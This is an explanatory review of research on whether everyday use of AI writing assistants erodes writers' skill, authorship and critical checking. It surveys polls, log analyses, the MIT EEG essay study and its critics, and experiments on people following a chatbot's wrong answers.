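# Measuring deskilling and loss of authorship from routine use of writing assistants

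## What writing assistants do, and what a writer could lose

A writing assistant is software that suggests, drafts or rewrites text for a writer. Spelling checkers have done this in a limited way for decades. The assistants that now get most attention run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or transform a passage it is given. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the best known.

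People who use a writing assistant every day hand it work that they used to do themselves, which raises two common fears. The first is deskilling, a lasting decline in a skill that a person once had, caused by a lack of practice. The second is loss of authorship. Someone may sign a report without having decided what it claims or chosen its words, and may not feel that it is really theirs. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 28 for *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes people learn less.

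### Kinds of assistance, and who uses them

The lightest help corrects errors already on the page, such as a misspelling or a wrong verb ending. Next-word suggestions appear while the writer is still forming the sentence, and the writer takes or ignores each one. For heavier help, a language model can rework a sentence or a whole document, propose ideas or an outline, draft a paragraph, or turn a one-line instruction into a finished piece, which the writer may or may not edit.

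Most people who write with AI stay near the lighter end. In an August 2025 YouGov poll of US adults, 50% of those who used AI to write used it to generate ideas, and 48% used it to revise particular sentences or phrases. Fewer used it to write parts of a document (35%) or to revise a whole one (33%). Only 18% had it write entire documents that they then edited, and 8% sent such documents unedited. Frequent users seem to use it more heavily, as 35% of them had AI write whole documents for them to edit, compared with 10% of occasional users.

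Estimates of how many people use AI to write depend a good deal on the question. In the 2025 poll, 60% of Americans said they never used AI to write. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* gives 51% for 2026, and over the same period the share who write with AI at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. But when YouGov asked about specific tasks in April (*AI Usage*, 2026), only 24% had used AI to draft or proofread something and 20% to write an email, while 52% said they would not consider using it for an email. Part of the gap is probably people who ask a chatbot for ideas and then write the text themselves, since they use AI to write in the broad sense but would answer no to both narrower questions.

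Chatbot use for any purpose is more widespread. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots, roughly a quarter use them daily, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The two polls can't both be right about the level of use unless their questions measured different things, so the upward trend is more reliable than either figure.

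Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026. Among those workers, writing and editing was the most common use (51%), just ahead of search and research (49%), so about one in four US workers used AI to write or edit at work.

Message logs also show that people often use assistants for writing. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that writing dominates work-related use. Lira and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which writing made up 24% of all messages and 40% of work-related ones. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to modify existing text instead of producing something new. Newer data give no comparable percentage, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among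 the three leading uses, now among more than a billion people, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows that writing comes up more often in work messages than in others. Both 2026 datasets leave out accounts managed by organisations, so they probably miss a good deal of office writing.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports that 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. This figure is an estimate from a detection program that looks for typical AI wording, and it counts both pages that a model wrote and pages that a model heavily edited.

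### What the assistant takes over

Psychologists who study writing treat it as a kind of problem-solving. Chen (2026), in *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, summarises the usual division of the work into planning, translation and review. Planning means deciding what to say, to whom and in what order. Translation means putting the plan into words, and review means reading and changing the text. Writers move back and forth between these steps. For example, someone halfway down a page may find that the second argument contradicts the first and go back to the plan.

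The kinds of assistance cut into this work at different places.

| Kind of assistance | What it takes over | What it leaves to the writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling and grammar correction | The mechanical part of review | Everything that concerns meaning |
| Next-word or next-phrase suggestion | Small pieces of putting into words | The plan, and a yes or no to each suggestion |
| Ideas and outlines | Part of planning | Choosing among the ideas, wording, review |
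| Rewriting a passage or document | Much of review, and a second round of wording | The plan and the first draft |
| A full draft from an instruction | Most of planning and nearly all the wording | The instruction, and as much review as the writer cares to do |

Real requests don't always fit neatly into the table's categories. "Improve this paragraph" may produce the same argument with better punctuation, or a different argument. Chen therefore also sorts the handed-over work by depth, from the surface (grammar, vocabulary and local phrasing) through structure (outline and sequence) and ideas (claims, examples and points of view) to reasoning (how the evidence supports the claim and what an opponent would reply). Handing over any of this is called cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to reduce the mental work a task demands. Chen argues that a single request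 for reasoning may matter more to a learner's development than several requests about wording. If so, counting prompts or hours with the assistant is a poor way to measure how much the writer has given up.

### What a writer could lose

Researchers have looked for at least six losses:

- Effort: the writer does less mental work while producing the text.
- Critical engagement: the writer accepts what the assistant produces instead of questioning, checking and revising it.
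- Skill: the writer does worse than before once the assistant is gone, or never learns to do well in the first place.
- Authorship: the assistant settles what the text claims and how it puts it, or the writer stops feeling that the text is their own.
- Individual style: the habits of wording that mark one person's prose disappear from it.
- Diversity across writers: texts by different people grow more alike, which nobody can see by looking at one writer.

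These losses need not occur together, so one measurement can't cover them all. A writer's style can disappear from the text while the writer's skill remains. Suppose an engineer now has a model draft a weekly report from a page of notes. The engineer checks each figure, removes a conclusion that the data don't support, and leaves the rest in the model's wording. Over time, the reports come to sound like everybody else's. Then one week the service is down, and the engineer writes a report alone that is as good as the ones from years ago.

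A colleague down the hall has given the model fifty old reports to imitate and approves whatever it writes. Anyone in the building would still recognise the colleague's voice in the new reports, including the dry asides. But the colleague has lost the skill of interpreting the data, and on the Friday without the service can't work out what the week's numbers mean.

Measures of time, effort and skill can also diverge. In an experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised alone, but afterwards wrote better letters without it. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time writing since they began using AI at work, while most report no change in mental effort. Although these are self-reports about the whole job, they are a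 reason not to assume that people who spend less time writing also think less.

### What people do with a tool, and what stays with them

The engineer's ordinary Friday and the Friday without the service require different measurements. Chen takes the distinction from the education researchers Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, who separated effects *with* a technology, which are what a person achieves while using it, from effects *of* it, which are what remains in the person after the tool is gone. For writing, effects with an assistant show up in the quality of the work while it is available (assisted performance), and effects of the assistant show up in how well the same person writes without it (unassisted performance).

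Evidence that an assistant improves a person's text implies very little about whether it improves their skill, and vice versa. A ghostwriter, for example, would improve most people's essays without teaching them anything. The information scientist Kevin Crowston makes the same point about programmers in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), describing people who perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI". To measure the skill a writer retains, researchers use a withdrawal test, in which they remove the assistant and compare former users with people who never had it.

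Poor unassisted work can mean several things, which examples from other trades help to distinguish. *Scientific American* describes a trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learnt. Those with the assistant averaged 50%, and those without it 67%. The assistant group failed to acquire knowledge that the task would otherwise have given them, but they didn't lose any they already had.

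The same article reports on endoscopists in Poland, who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they began using an AI system that flags precancerous growths. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. That looks like a decline in a skill they already had. But three months is short, and a decline that appears soon after people get used to help may fade once they work alone again. A 2018 study of accountants comes closer to showing deskilling in the full sense. The accountants had relied on an automated system without AI for more than ten years, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

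### Random assignment, effect size and confidence interval

Simply testing people who write with AI against people who don't would be close to worthless as a way to look for harm, because the two groups already differ. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 76% of Americans aged 65 and over never used AI to write, compared with 43% of adults under 30, so the test would largely compare younger people with older ones. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the assistant. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, talent, motivation and traits nobody recorded. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the assistant is the likely reason.

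Lira and colleagues had 2,238 people rewrite a bad cover letter as a pretest and take a short lesson on good professional writing. They then randomly assigned each person to practise with an AI tool, practise without it, or skip practice. At the end, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI. Chen could not randomise individual students, so Chen assigned six whole university classes, two to each condition. Differences between classes, such as a better timetable or keener students, could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the AI rules, which is why Chen calls the study quasi-experimental.

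Studies score writing on all sorts of scales, so researchers often convert a result into an effect size, here Cohen's d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ typical spread of individual scores

In the cover-letter experiment, people who practised with AI scored an average of 0.38 standard deviations higher than people who practised alone (d = 0.38). A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person lies from the average. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average person who practised with AI would score higher than about 65% of those who practised alone, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The groups would still overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen person who practised with AI would write a better letter than a randomly chosen person who practised alone about 61% of the time. The practical gain was smaller than the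 65% figure may suggest. Judges who saw pairs of letters and chose the applicant they would rather interview picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from the practised-alone group 50% of the time.

Any such number would differ a little with other participants, so a confidence interval gives a range for it. Chen's students wrote some essays with AI, one group using it freely and another under rules that forbade, for instance, asking for complete paragraphs. On a five-point scale, the free users' assisted essays scored 0.21 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.36. If someone repeated the study many times and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Roughly, the data are consistent with anything from a trivial advantage to about a third of a point. When an interval includes zero, there may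 be no difference at all.

This interval barely excludes zero, and it comes from only six classes. A test designed for small numbers of classes gave a p-value of 0.064. This means that if the rules made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100, which is above the usual threshold of 5 in 100. Chen describes the comparison as imprecise. Neither figure accounts for faults in the design, and the interval would look the same if the gap arose only because the free users were the livelier classes.

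## Mental effort handed to the assistant

People often hand mental work to objects, mostly to their benefit. This is called cognitive offloading, and the kind and amount of work handed over vary. A shopper who writes a list no longer has to remember the items. Someone who splits a restaurant bill on a phone skips the arithmetic but still has to know what to divide by what. A student who asks a language model to argue for lowering the voting age skips most of the thinking that an essay is supposed to require, including finding the reasons, putting them in order and checking that they support the conclusion.

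Offloading often helps. *Redefining assessment tasks to promote students’ creativity and integrity* cites the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, who report that it improves performance in areas including memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. It can even help people learn. Chang (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, describes research in which saving material they had already studied helped people remember new material. Some effort remains, because people who look things up still have to remember where to look. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes an experiment whose participants remembered where to find information better than the information itself.

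Whether offloading harms a writer depends largely on whether the writer needs practice at the work the tool now does. *Redefining assessment tasks* gives the example of a law class, where lecturers might let students polish a brief with AI because the grade depends on the argument. In a language class, however, polishing the text is a large part of what students are there to learn.

### Four layers of writing work

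Chen divides writing into surface, structure, ideas and reasoning, which makes it easier to see what mental effort a request takes away from the writer. The invented requests below all concern one essay about whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

| Layer | Example request | Work the writer skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface | "Fix the grammar and find a better word for 'thing'." | Catching errors and choosing words |
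| Structure | "Put my six points in a sensible order." | Deciding what belongs together and what comes first |
| Ideas | "Give me some reasons to ban cars." | Finding something to say |
| Reasoning | "Explain why the fall in shop sales doesn't defeat my argument." | Working out what the evidence supports and how an opponent would reply |

Even a surface edit can change a claim. For example, asking for a more confident tone can turn "could reduce pollution" into "will reduce pollution". Outlines are also ambiguous, because a student can evaluate a suggested outline or simply fill it in.

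Chen's coders therefore looked at what the model produced, what the student kept and how the draft changed, as well as the prompts. They scored each layer from 1 (the student did the work) to 5 (the assistant did most of it and the student changed little). Two coders independently scored the same 84 records and mostly agreed, with weighted kappas of 0.79 to 0.86 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

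In practice, students who handed over a lot of one kind of work tended to hand over a lot of the others. Correlations between the layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.67, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether handing over reasoning does more damage than handing over structure.

### Logs, keystrokes and the clock

Prompts are the easiest thing to count. In *Profiling cognitive offloading in LLM-mediated synthesis writing* (2026), students sent a model an average of 5.8 prompts while writing an essay, with a standard deviation of 6.7, so some must have sent far more than others. But a student who hands over more of the work can send fewer prompts. A student who types "write my essay" and submits the result has sent one prompt, while a student who spends an hour arguing with the model over a single paragraph may send twenty.

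Borrowed text is a better guide. The same researchers looked for runs of five words that an essay shared with the model's output, and attributed text to the model if more than half of its snippets matched. This method catches pasting, but a student who takes over the model's whole argument and rewords every sentence will look entirely independent.

One way to measure what a writer has delegated is to ask who organised a passage instead of who worded it. *The layer of lesson preparation delegated to AI predicts classroom discourse quality* uses this approach in a study of 90 mathematics teachers who planned lessons with AI. If the order of the questions in a lesson plan came from the model, the researchers credited that part to the model even when the teacher had rewritten it. Teachers adopted the output directly in 51% of the 1,518 planning sessions. In another 23% they kept its structure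 but rewrote the text, and a search for matching words would miss many of these sessions.

Even a complete log misses what happens away from the keyboard. *What the submission does not show* (2026) sorted 59 chats in which students used a model for mathematics. Seventeen consisted mainly of requests to solve a problem, 19 of requests to explain a term, and 6 of students asking whether their own idea was correct. These categories are more informative than a bare count, but the paper points out that a prompt doesn't record the student's goal, how the student judged the last answer, or any reasoning between prompts. For example, a student who asks "Is this right?" may have spent ten minutes checking or may not have checked at all.

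Keystroke logs offer some evidence of mental effort because they record when a writer pauses, deletes and starts again. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025), researchers built two assistants, one to stimulate students' ideas and one to hamper them. They used how quickly the meaning of each student's text expanded during a session as a proxy for how fast the student was having ideas. The measure is clever but hard to interpret, because a pasted paragraph also adds meaning to a text, and a writer who pauses for a long time may be thinking deeply or may be distracted.

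Time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since less time need not mean less thought. Chen estimated how long students spent drafting from the first and last times they saved the file, minus recorded breaks of more than ten minutes. It helps to know what writers spent the time on as well. KQED describes a laboratory experiment in which students who revised with ChatGPT spent less time evaluating their essays and making sure they understood the assignment than students who had only a checklist. We would want writers to keep doing both, so this drop is more worrying than a drop in typing. But if a session has a fixed length, time spent talking to a chatbot leaves less time for other activities.

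### What writers report about themselves

Researchers rarely have logs of people's everyday writing, so they often use questionnaires. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using AI. In dependent offloading, people let AI do the core thinking. A typical item is "I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly". In autonomous offloading, people keep control and use the output as material, as in "I use AI suggestions as a starting point for my own thinking".

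Among 589 people, most of them Chinese university students, scores for dependent and autonomous offloading were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). The same person can do both, perhaps by having AI fill in a routine form and using it to test a thesis chapter. People who scored high on either kind found AI about equally helpful at the time. But four weeks after the first survey, dependent offloaders tended to rate their ability to work without AI lower (a correlation of −0.23), while autonomous offloaders tended to rate theirs higher (0.20).

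Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether those ratings were right. They also didn't measure people's confidence at the start, so people who already doubted their ability may have leaned on AI more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for future work with unaided tasks and interaction logs.

Chang's AI cognitive offloading scale groups its 20 items by the kind of work a student hands to AI. Five concern memory, such as searching old chats instead of trying to recall something. Ten concern help with tasks, such as having AI write a first draft and making only small changes. The other five concern judgement, such as letting AI make the final choice between options. Chang developed the scale with 665 Chinese college students and tested it on another 1,123. When 99 students took it again a month later, their scores kept almost the same order (a correlation of 0.94).

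Stable answers can still be wrong, however, and some items cover opinions about AI rather than behaviour. Students are asked whether delegating part of a complex academic task is "a smart strategy" and whether AI's learning suggestions are generally trustworthy. A student who likes AI but seldom uses it could agree with both. Chang checked the scale mainly against other questionnaires. As expected, students with high scores reported more dependence on AI and less monitoring of their own learning. But the judgement items had no significant relationship with how much students enjoy hard thinking, which is odd if those items identify people who would rather avoid it.

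Chen offers some evidence that people's reports match what they actually did. Students answered a 16-item questionnaire about the same four layers that the coders scored. Their answers correlated with the coders' scores at 0.73 for surface work, 0.70 for structure, 0.66 for ideas and 0.77 for reasoning, so each measure accounted for roughly half the variation in the other.

The conditions were about as favourable to accurate self-reporting as they could be, though. Students knew that the researchers were logging their chats, and one group had to write down what they did with each AI suggestion. The groups also worked under very different rules, so students could give roughly accurate answers just by remembering their own group's rules, which may have raised the correlations. The correlations reflect only the order of the students, so they could be perfect even if everyone reported half of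 what they had handed over. People surveyed about their habits over the past year have no log to remind them, so their answers are probably less accurate than the students'.

### The MIT essay study

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tried to observe mental effort more directly by recording people's brain activity while they wrote. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the team, led from the MIT Media Lab, recruited 60 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston. The results cover 54 of them. Each had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question from a US college entrance test, such as whether we should always think before we speak.

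Eighteen people could use only ChatGPT, 18 could use only Google search without AI answers, and 18 had no tools. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions, staying in the same group. In a fourth session, 18 of the 54 switched and returned to a topic from an earlier session. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The study took four months.

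The writers wore electrode caps for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage changes that brain activity produces. The researchers analysed connectivity, meaning how closely the signal at one electrode is statistically linked to the signal at another, in separate frequency bands for slower and faster rhythms. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

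In an interview after each session, the researchers asked the writers to quote from the essay they had just finished. This is an easy way to test whether a writer processed the wording, since people tend to remember sentences they have worked on. The ChatGPT group did significantly worse than both other groups and felt the least ownership of their essays.

In the fourth session, people who had stopped using ChatGPT showed more brain connectivity than before, but less in the alpha and beta frequency bands than people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that over the four months the ChatGPT users had "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

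Kosmyna and her colleagues are more careful on the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, where they call the study preliminary. They note that all the participants came from a few nearby institutions and that their analysis did not separate idea generation from writing. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Kosmyna also warns against overinterpreting the results, since a study of a few dozen people over a short time can't settle whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think.

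### What the brain recordings can support

In *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the dataset but argue that Kosmyna and colleagues read too much into it. They wrote the critique partly to help prepare the June 2025 preprint for peer-reviewed publication.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study with three groups and four measurements needs about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. By the same formula, the more common target of 80% would take about 100 participants, and with 54, the chance would be roughly even. Small studies miss many real differences and tend to exaggerate the ones they find, because only an unusually large result reaches statistical significance.

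The number of comparisons is a bigger worry. Kosmyna and colleagues apparently ran a separate analysis for each pair of electrodes, up to a limit of 1,000, and did not make clear how they chose the pairs. Even if the tools made no difference, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold of 5 in 100 would produce about 50 "significant" results. The researchers mention using a statistical correction for this problem "when multiple comparisons were involved", but they don't give the level they set, and they compare their results only with the ordinary threshold. A reader therefore can't tell how many of the reported connections would remain significant after a proper correction.

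In the study, a significant connection is a link between two electrodes that was stronger in one group than in another. A group with few significant connections may therefore still have had many links that were strong in absolute terms. The ranking of the groups is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. When Stanković and colleagues counted connections in the beta band, the ChatGPT group had more than the group without tools, and in some bands it also had more than the search group.

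Even if the ChatGPT users did have weaker connectivity, it wouldn't follow that they thought less. Stanković and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. Kosmyna similarly says in Scientific American that more connectivity may mean that someone is deeply engaged, but may also mean that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed.

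The groups were also doing different things. Someone without tools spends 20 minutes composing sentences, while someone with ChatGPT spends part of that time reading and choosing, so their brain activity would probably differ. Because the researchers did not split the recordings by stage, they can't tell whether the ChatGPT group put less effort into the same activity or did a different mix of activities.

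### Cognitive debt and the fourth session

The study's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", a phrase that has spread widely. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains that it adapts the debt metaphor Cunningham introduced for software in 1992. A team that ships immature code saves time at first, but the code's poor quality slows down later work. Similarly, a writer who hands over thinking now would later think less well alone.

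*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' AI use, raises the possibility of a cycle in which students who delegate get worse at working alone, so they need AI more and practise even less. The researchers did not observe the full cycle.

Other researchers define cognitive debt differently. *The Comprehension Gap* cites Storey, who uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding of the system it is building. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which mathematically models how people come to depend on AI, defines it as AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. By that definition, a writer can accumulate debt without losing any ability. For example, someone who never learnt statistics takes on a lot of debt by publishing an analysis that a model wrote, but knows no less about statistics than before.

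Showing debt in the sense most people take from the MIT study requires evidence of later harm. Only the fourth session could provide it, and its 18 participants were split between two kinds of switch. Those who gave up ChatGPT were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the people they were compared with had already practiced doing so. The former ChatGPT users were also returning to an old topic, and Adam Green, a neuroscientist quoted in Scientific American, notes that rewriting may draw on different mental resources from writing about something new. To rule out an effect of rewriting, Stanković and colleagues suggest adding people who return to a familiar topic with the same tool as before.

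The switch in the other direction makes the debt explanation harder to accept. Connectivity rose when people who had written without tools were given ChatGPT, but it should have fallen if using ChatGPT lowers it. Kosmyna suggests that timing may matter, and that writers get more out of the tool when they have already worked through a topic alone. A new tool or a familiar topic could also raise connectivity whatever the writer did before, and the study can't separate these explanations.

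The preprint contradicts itself on the behavioural result from the fourth session. According to the results section, people who had given up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just started using it, but according to the discussion, they quoted them less accurately. One figure also shows a group that moved from no tools to the search engine, although the design included no such group. Until Kosmyna and colleagues resolve these inconsistencies, the fourth session does not provide evidence of cognitive debt.

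The quoting result from the earlier sessions holds up better but is narrow. Stanković and colleagues want more detail on how the original researchers matched quotations to essays, and they point out that ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to remember. They also doubt that reciting one sentence tests learning well. The original researchers also asked people about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

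Many ChatGPT users couldn't quote their sentences, most likely because they had never composed them. This is good evidence that they handed over the wording, and perhaps some of the thinking behind it, while they wrote. It isn't evidence of how well they would write a month later. Outside help in general doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the people who used Google could quote their essays about as well as the people who had no tools.

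## Whether writers question what the assistant gives them

Critical engagement means questioning, checking and revising what the assistant produces. The amount a writer delegates doesn't determine how critically they engage. One writer may have a model draft a grant report and then check every line against the accounts, while another accepts a whole list of grammar corrections without noticing that one of them reverses the meaning of a sentence.

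Suppose a researcher and a press officer at a housing charity each ask an assistant for a paragraph on rising rents, get the same text, and publish it unchanged. The researcher has looked up both figures in it and considered whether they support the last sentence. The press officer hasn't read it. Both have delegated the same work, and their published texts and edit histories are identical, but only the researcher engaged critically. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that people who leave AI text unedited may have thought carefully about that decision. The mathematics teachers who adopted AI lesson plans directly in half of their sessions could likewise have read the plans closely or not at all.

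Critical engagement also differs from the ability to think critically. The press officer may be very good at spotting a weak argument when asked to. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, describes an online self-check that includes a small test of this ability, in which users read a short paragraph about a research claim and pick its main flaw from four options. A person could pass such a test every time and still publish the assistant's paragraphs without reading them.

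The questionnaire in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) comes closer to measuring engagement. It covers whether people verify AI output, reflect on using AI responsibly, and understand how the models work. The researchers usefully checked the scores against what people did in tasks involving AI. But people can know how a model works without checking its output.

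### Confidence and checking at work

Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks. The 936 usable examples included emails and reports, but also code, images and searches for facts. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

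Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with roughly half the odds of reporting it, so a worker with a 60% chance would drop to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the result went with about 36% higher odds.

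Many participants also explained what kept them from thinking critically. Trust in the AI or reliance on it came up most often (83 people), while 55 considered the task trivial and 44 lacked time. One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, which left little time to think about the output. Others wanted to do better but had trouble inspecting the AI's answers (58 people), often because they didn't know the subject, or improving them (72 people). One of the 72 got negative feedback from colleagues on a document that ChatGPT had helped write, and didn't know how to improve it.

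Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's ability, although Fortune (2025) read the survey as linking heavy reliance on chatbots with "weaker critical thinking", which sounds like a loss of ability. Their introduction mentions judgement becoming "atrophied", but there they are summarising a 1983 argument about automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

The survey also doesn't establish that confidence in AI makes people less critical, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. People are probably most confident in AI on easy tasks, which need less checking anyway, and the researchers didn't measure difficulty. They also surveyed only regular users, so they can't say how critical the same people would be without AI.

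The answers also depend on how well people can observe their own thinking. Someone who overlooks an error doesn't know there is one to report. Before asking the questions, Lee and colleagues gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of a generated email. The examples probably helped participants recognise what they had done, but participants may also have inferred from them how a conscientious worker would answer.

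### Gerlich's survey of 666 people

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported that those who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. The article gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, without explaining the difference. AI use would account for about 24% of the variation in the scores if the first figure is correct, and about 46% if the second is.

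Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that the journal had printed twice, but did not correct this discrepancy. The replacement table covers a different variable, how often people do activities that require deep thinking, yet its figures for the effect of education are the same as those for critical thinking.

The questionnaire is a bigger problem. Gerlich cites the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people evaluate arguments and solve problems, as a basis for the scores. But the eight critical thinking questions in the article's appendix are all self-ratings, such as how often people compare information from several sources. Four of the eight are about scepticism towards AI. People who trust AI will tend to use it more and question it less, so the wording alone would produce some negative correlation between AI use and the scores. The question about AI use gives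 virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, the offloading questions concern search engines and phones, and none of them is about writing.

Even with better questions, a survey at a single point in time couldn't show that AI use came first. People who dislike checking things may take to AI more readily. Age could also affect both answers, since the youngest participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, but Gerlich's regression table includes education and not age. At most, the survey shows that people who say they use AI a lot also say they question information less.

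### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) avoided these problems by controlling the AI's answers and recording what people did with them. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

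Participants with access to a chatbot could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, at random and always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

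Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which people keep reasoning for themselves. Across the experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. People rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and in the remaining 7% of cases they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

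The 73% probably overstates how many people failed to think. People without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same obvious answer that the chatbot gave. Someone who worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered.

The fall in accuracy is a safer measure. In the first experiment, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, although people consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles. If the wrong answers had no effect when people didn't consult it, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points when people did. That effect is still large, and the wrong answers probably caused it, because the experiment randomized when the chatbot was wrong.

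People were also poor judges of how they had done. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how carefully they check.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave assigned the groups at random, so the difference shows how much checking can vary among people of similar ability. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also revealed that the chatbot made mistakes.

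However, the incentives didn't clearly make the chatbot less harmful. With pay and feedback, people solved 64% of puzzles without a chatbot and 46% with one that gave wrong answers, a drop of 18 points. Without pay and feedback, the figures were 42% and 31%, a drop of 11 points. In the second experiment, lack of time, which many of the surveyed workers blamed, hardly changed how often people followed a wrong answer. They did so 72% of the time with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and 75% of the time without one, though the limit did lower accuracy.

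These puzzles differ from most writing because they are short and have one right answer. A paragraph makes several claims, and its writer may know the subject well and have a reputation to protect. Shaw and Nave also had no group that took advice from a person, so we can't tell whether people question a chatbot less than they would question a colleague. They accept that it can be sensible to defer to a system that is usually better than you are, and few people would expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time.

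### Does the effort move from composing to checking?

People who write with AI may think as much as before, but about different things. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. For example, one participant, a lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws, spent time checking them because it made things up. Another had it write a promotional blog post and had to edit the result heavily.

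The same survey allows a rough test, because participants reported whether each of six mental activities took more or less effort with AI than without it.

| Activity | Less effort | About the same | More effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling information | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and understanding ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
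| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Evaluation took less effort in 55% of the examples and more in 16%, which suggests that effort did not simply shift from the other activities to evaluation. However, effort fell less often for evaluation than for the other activities and rose more often, so checking probably takes up a larger share of a smaller total.

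The figures could also arise without any loss of critical thinking. One participant, who used to wait for several rounds of comments from other people, now asks the AI for alternative versions and compares them, which is easier but no less critical. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused making less effort overall with making less effort to think critically.

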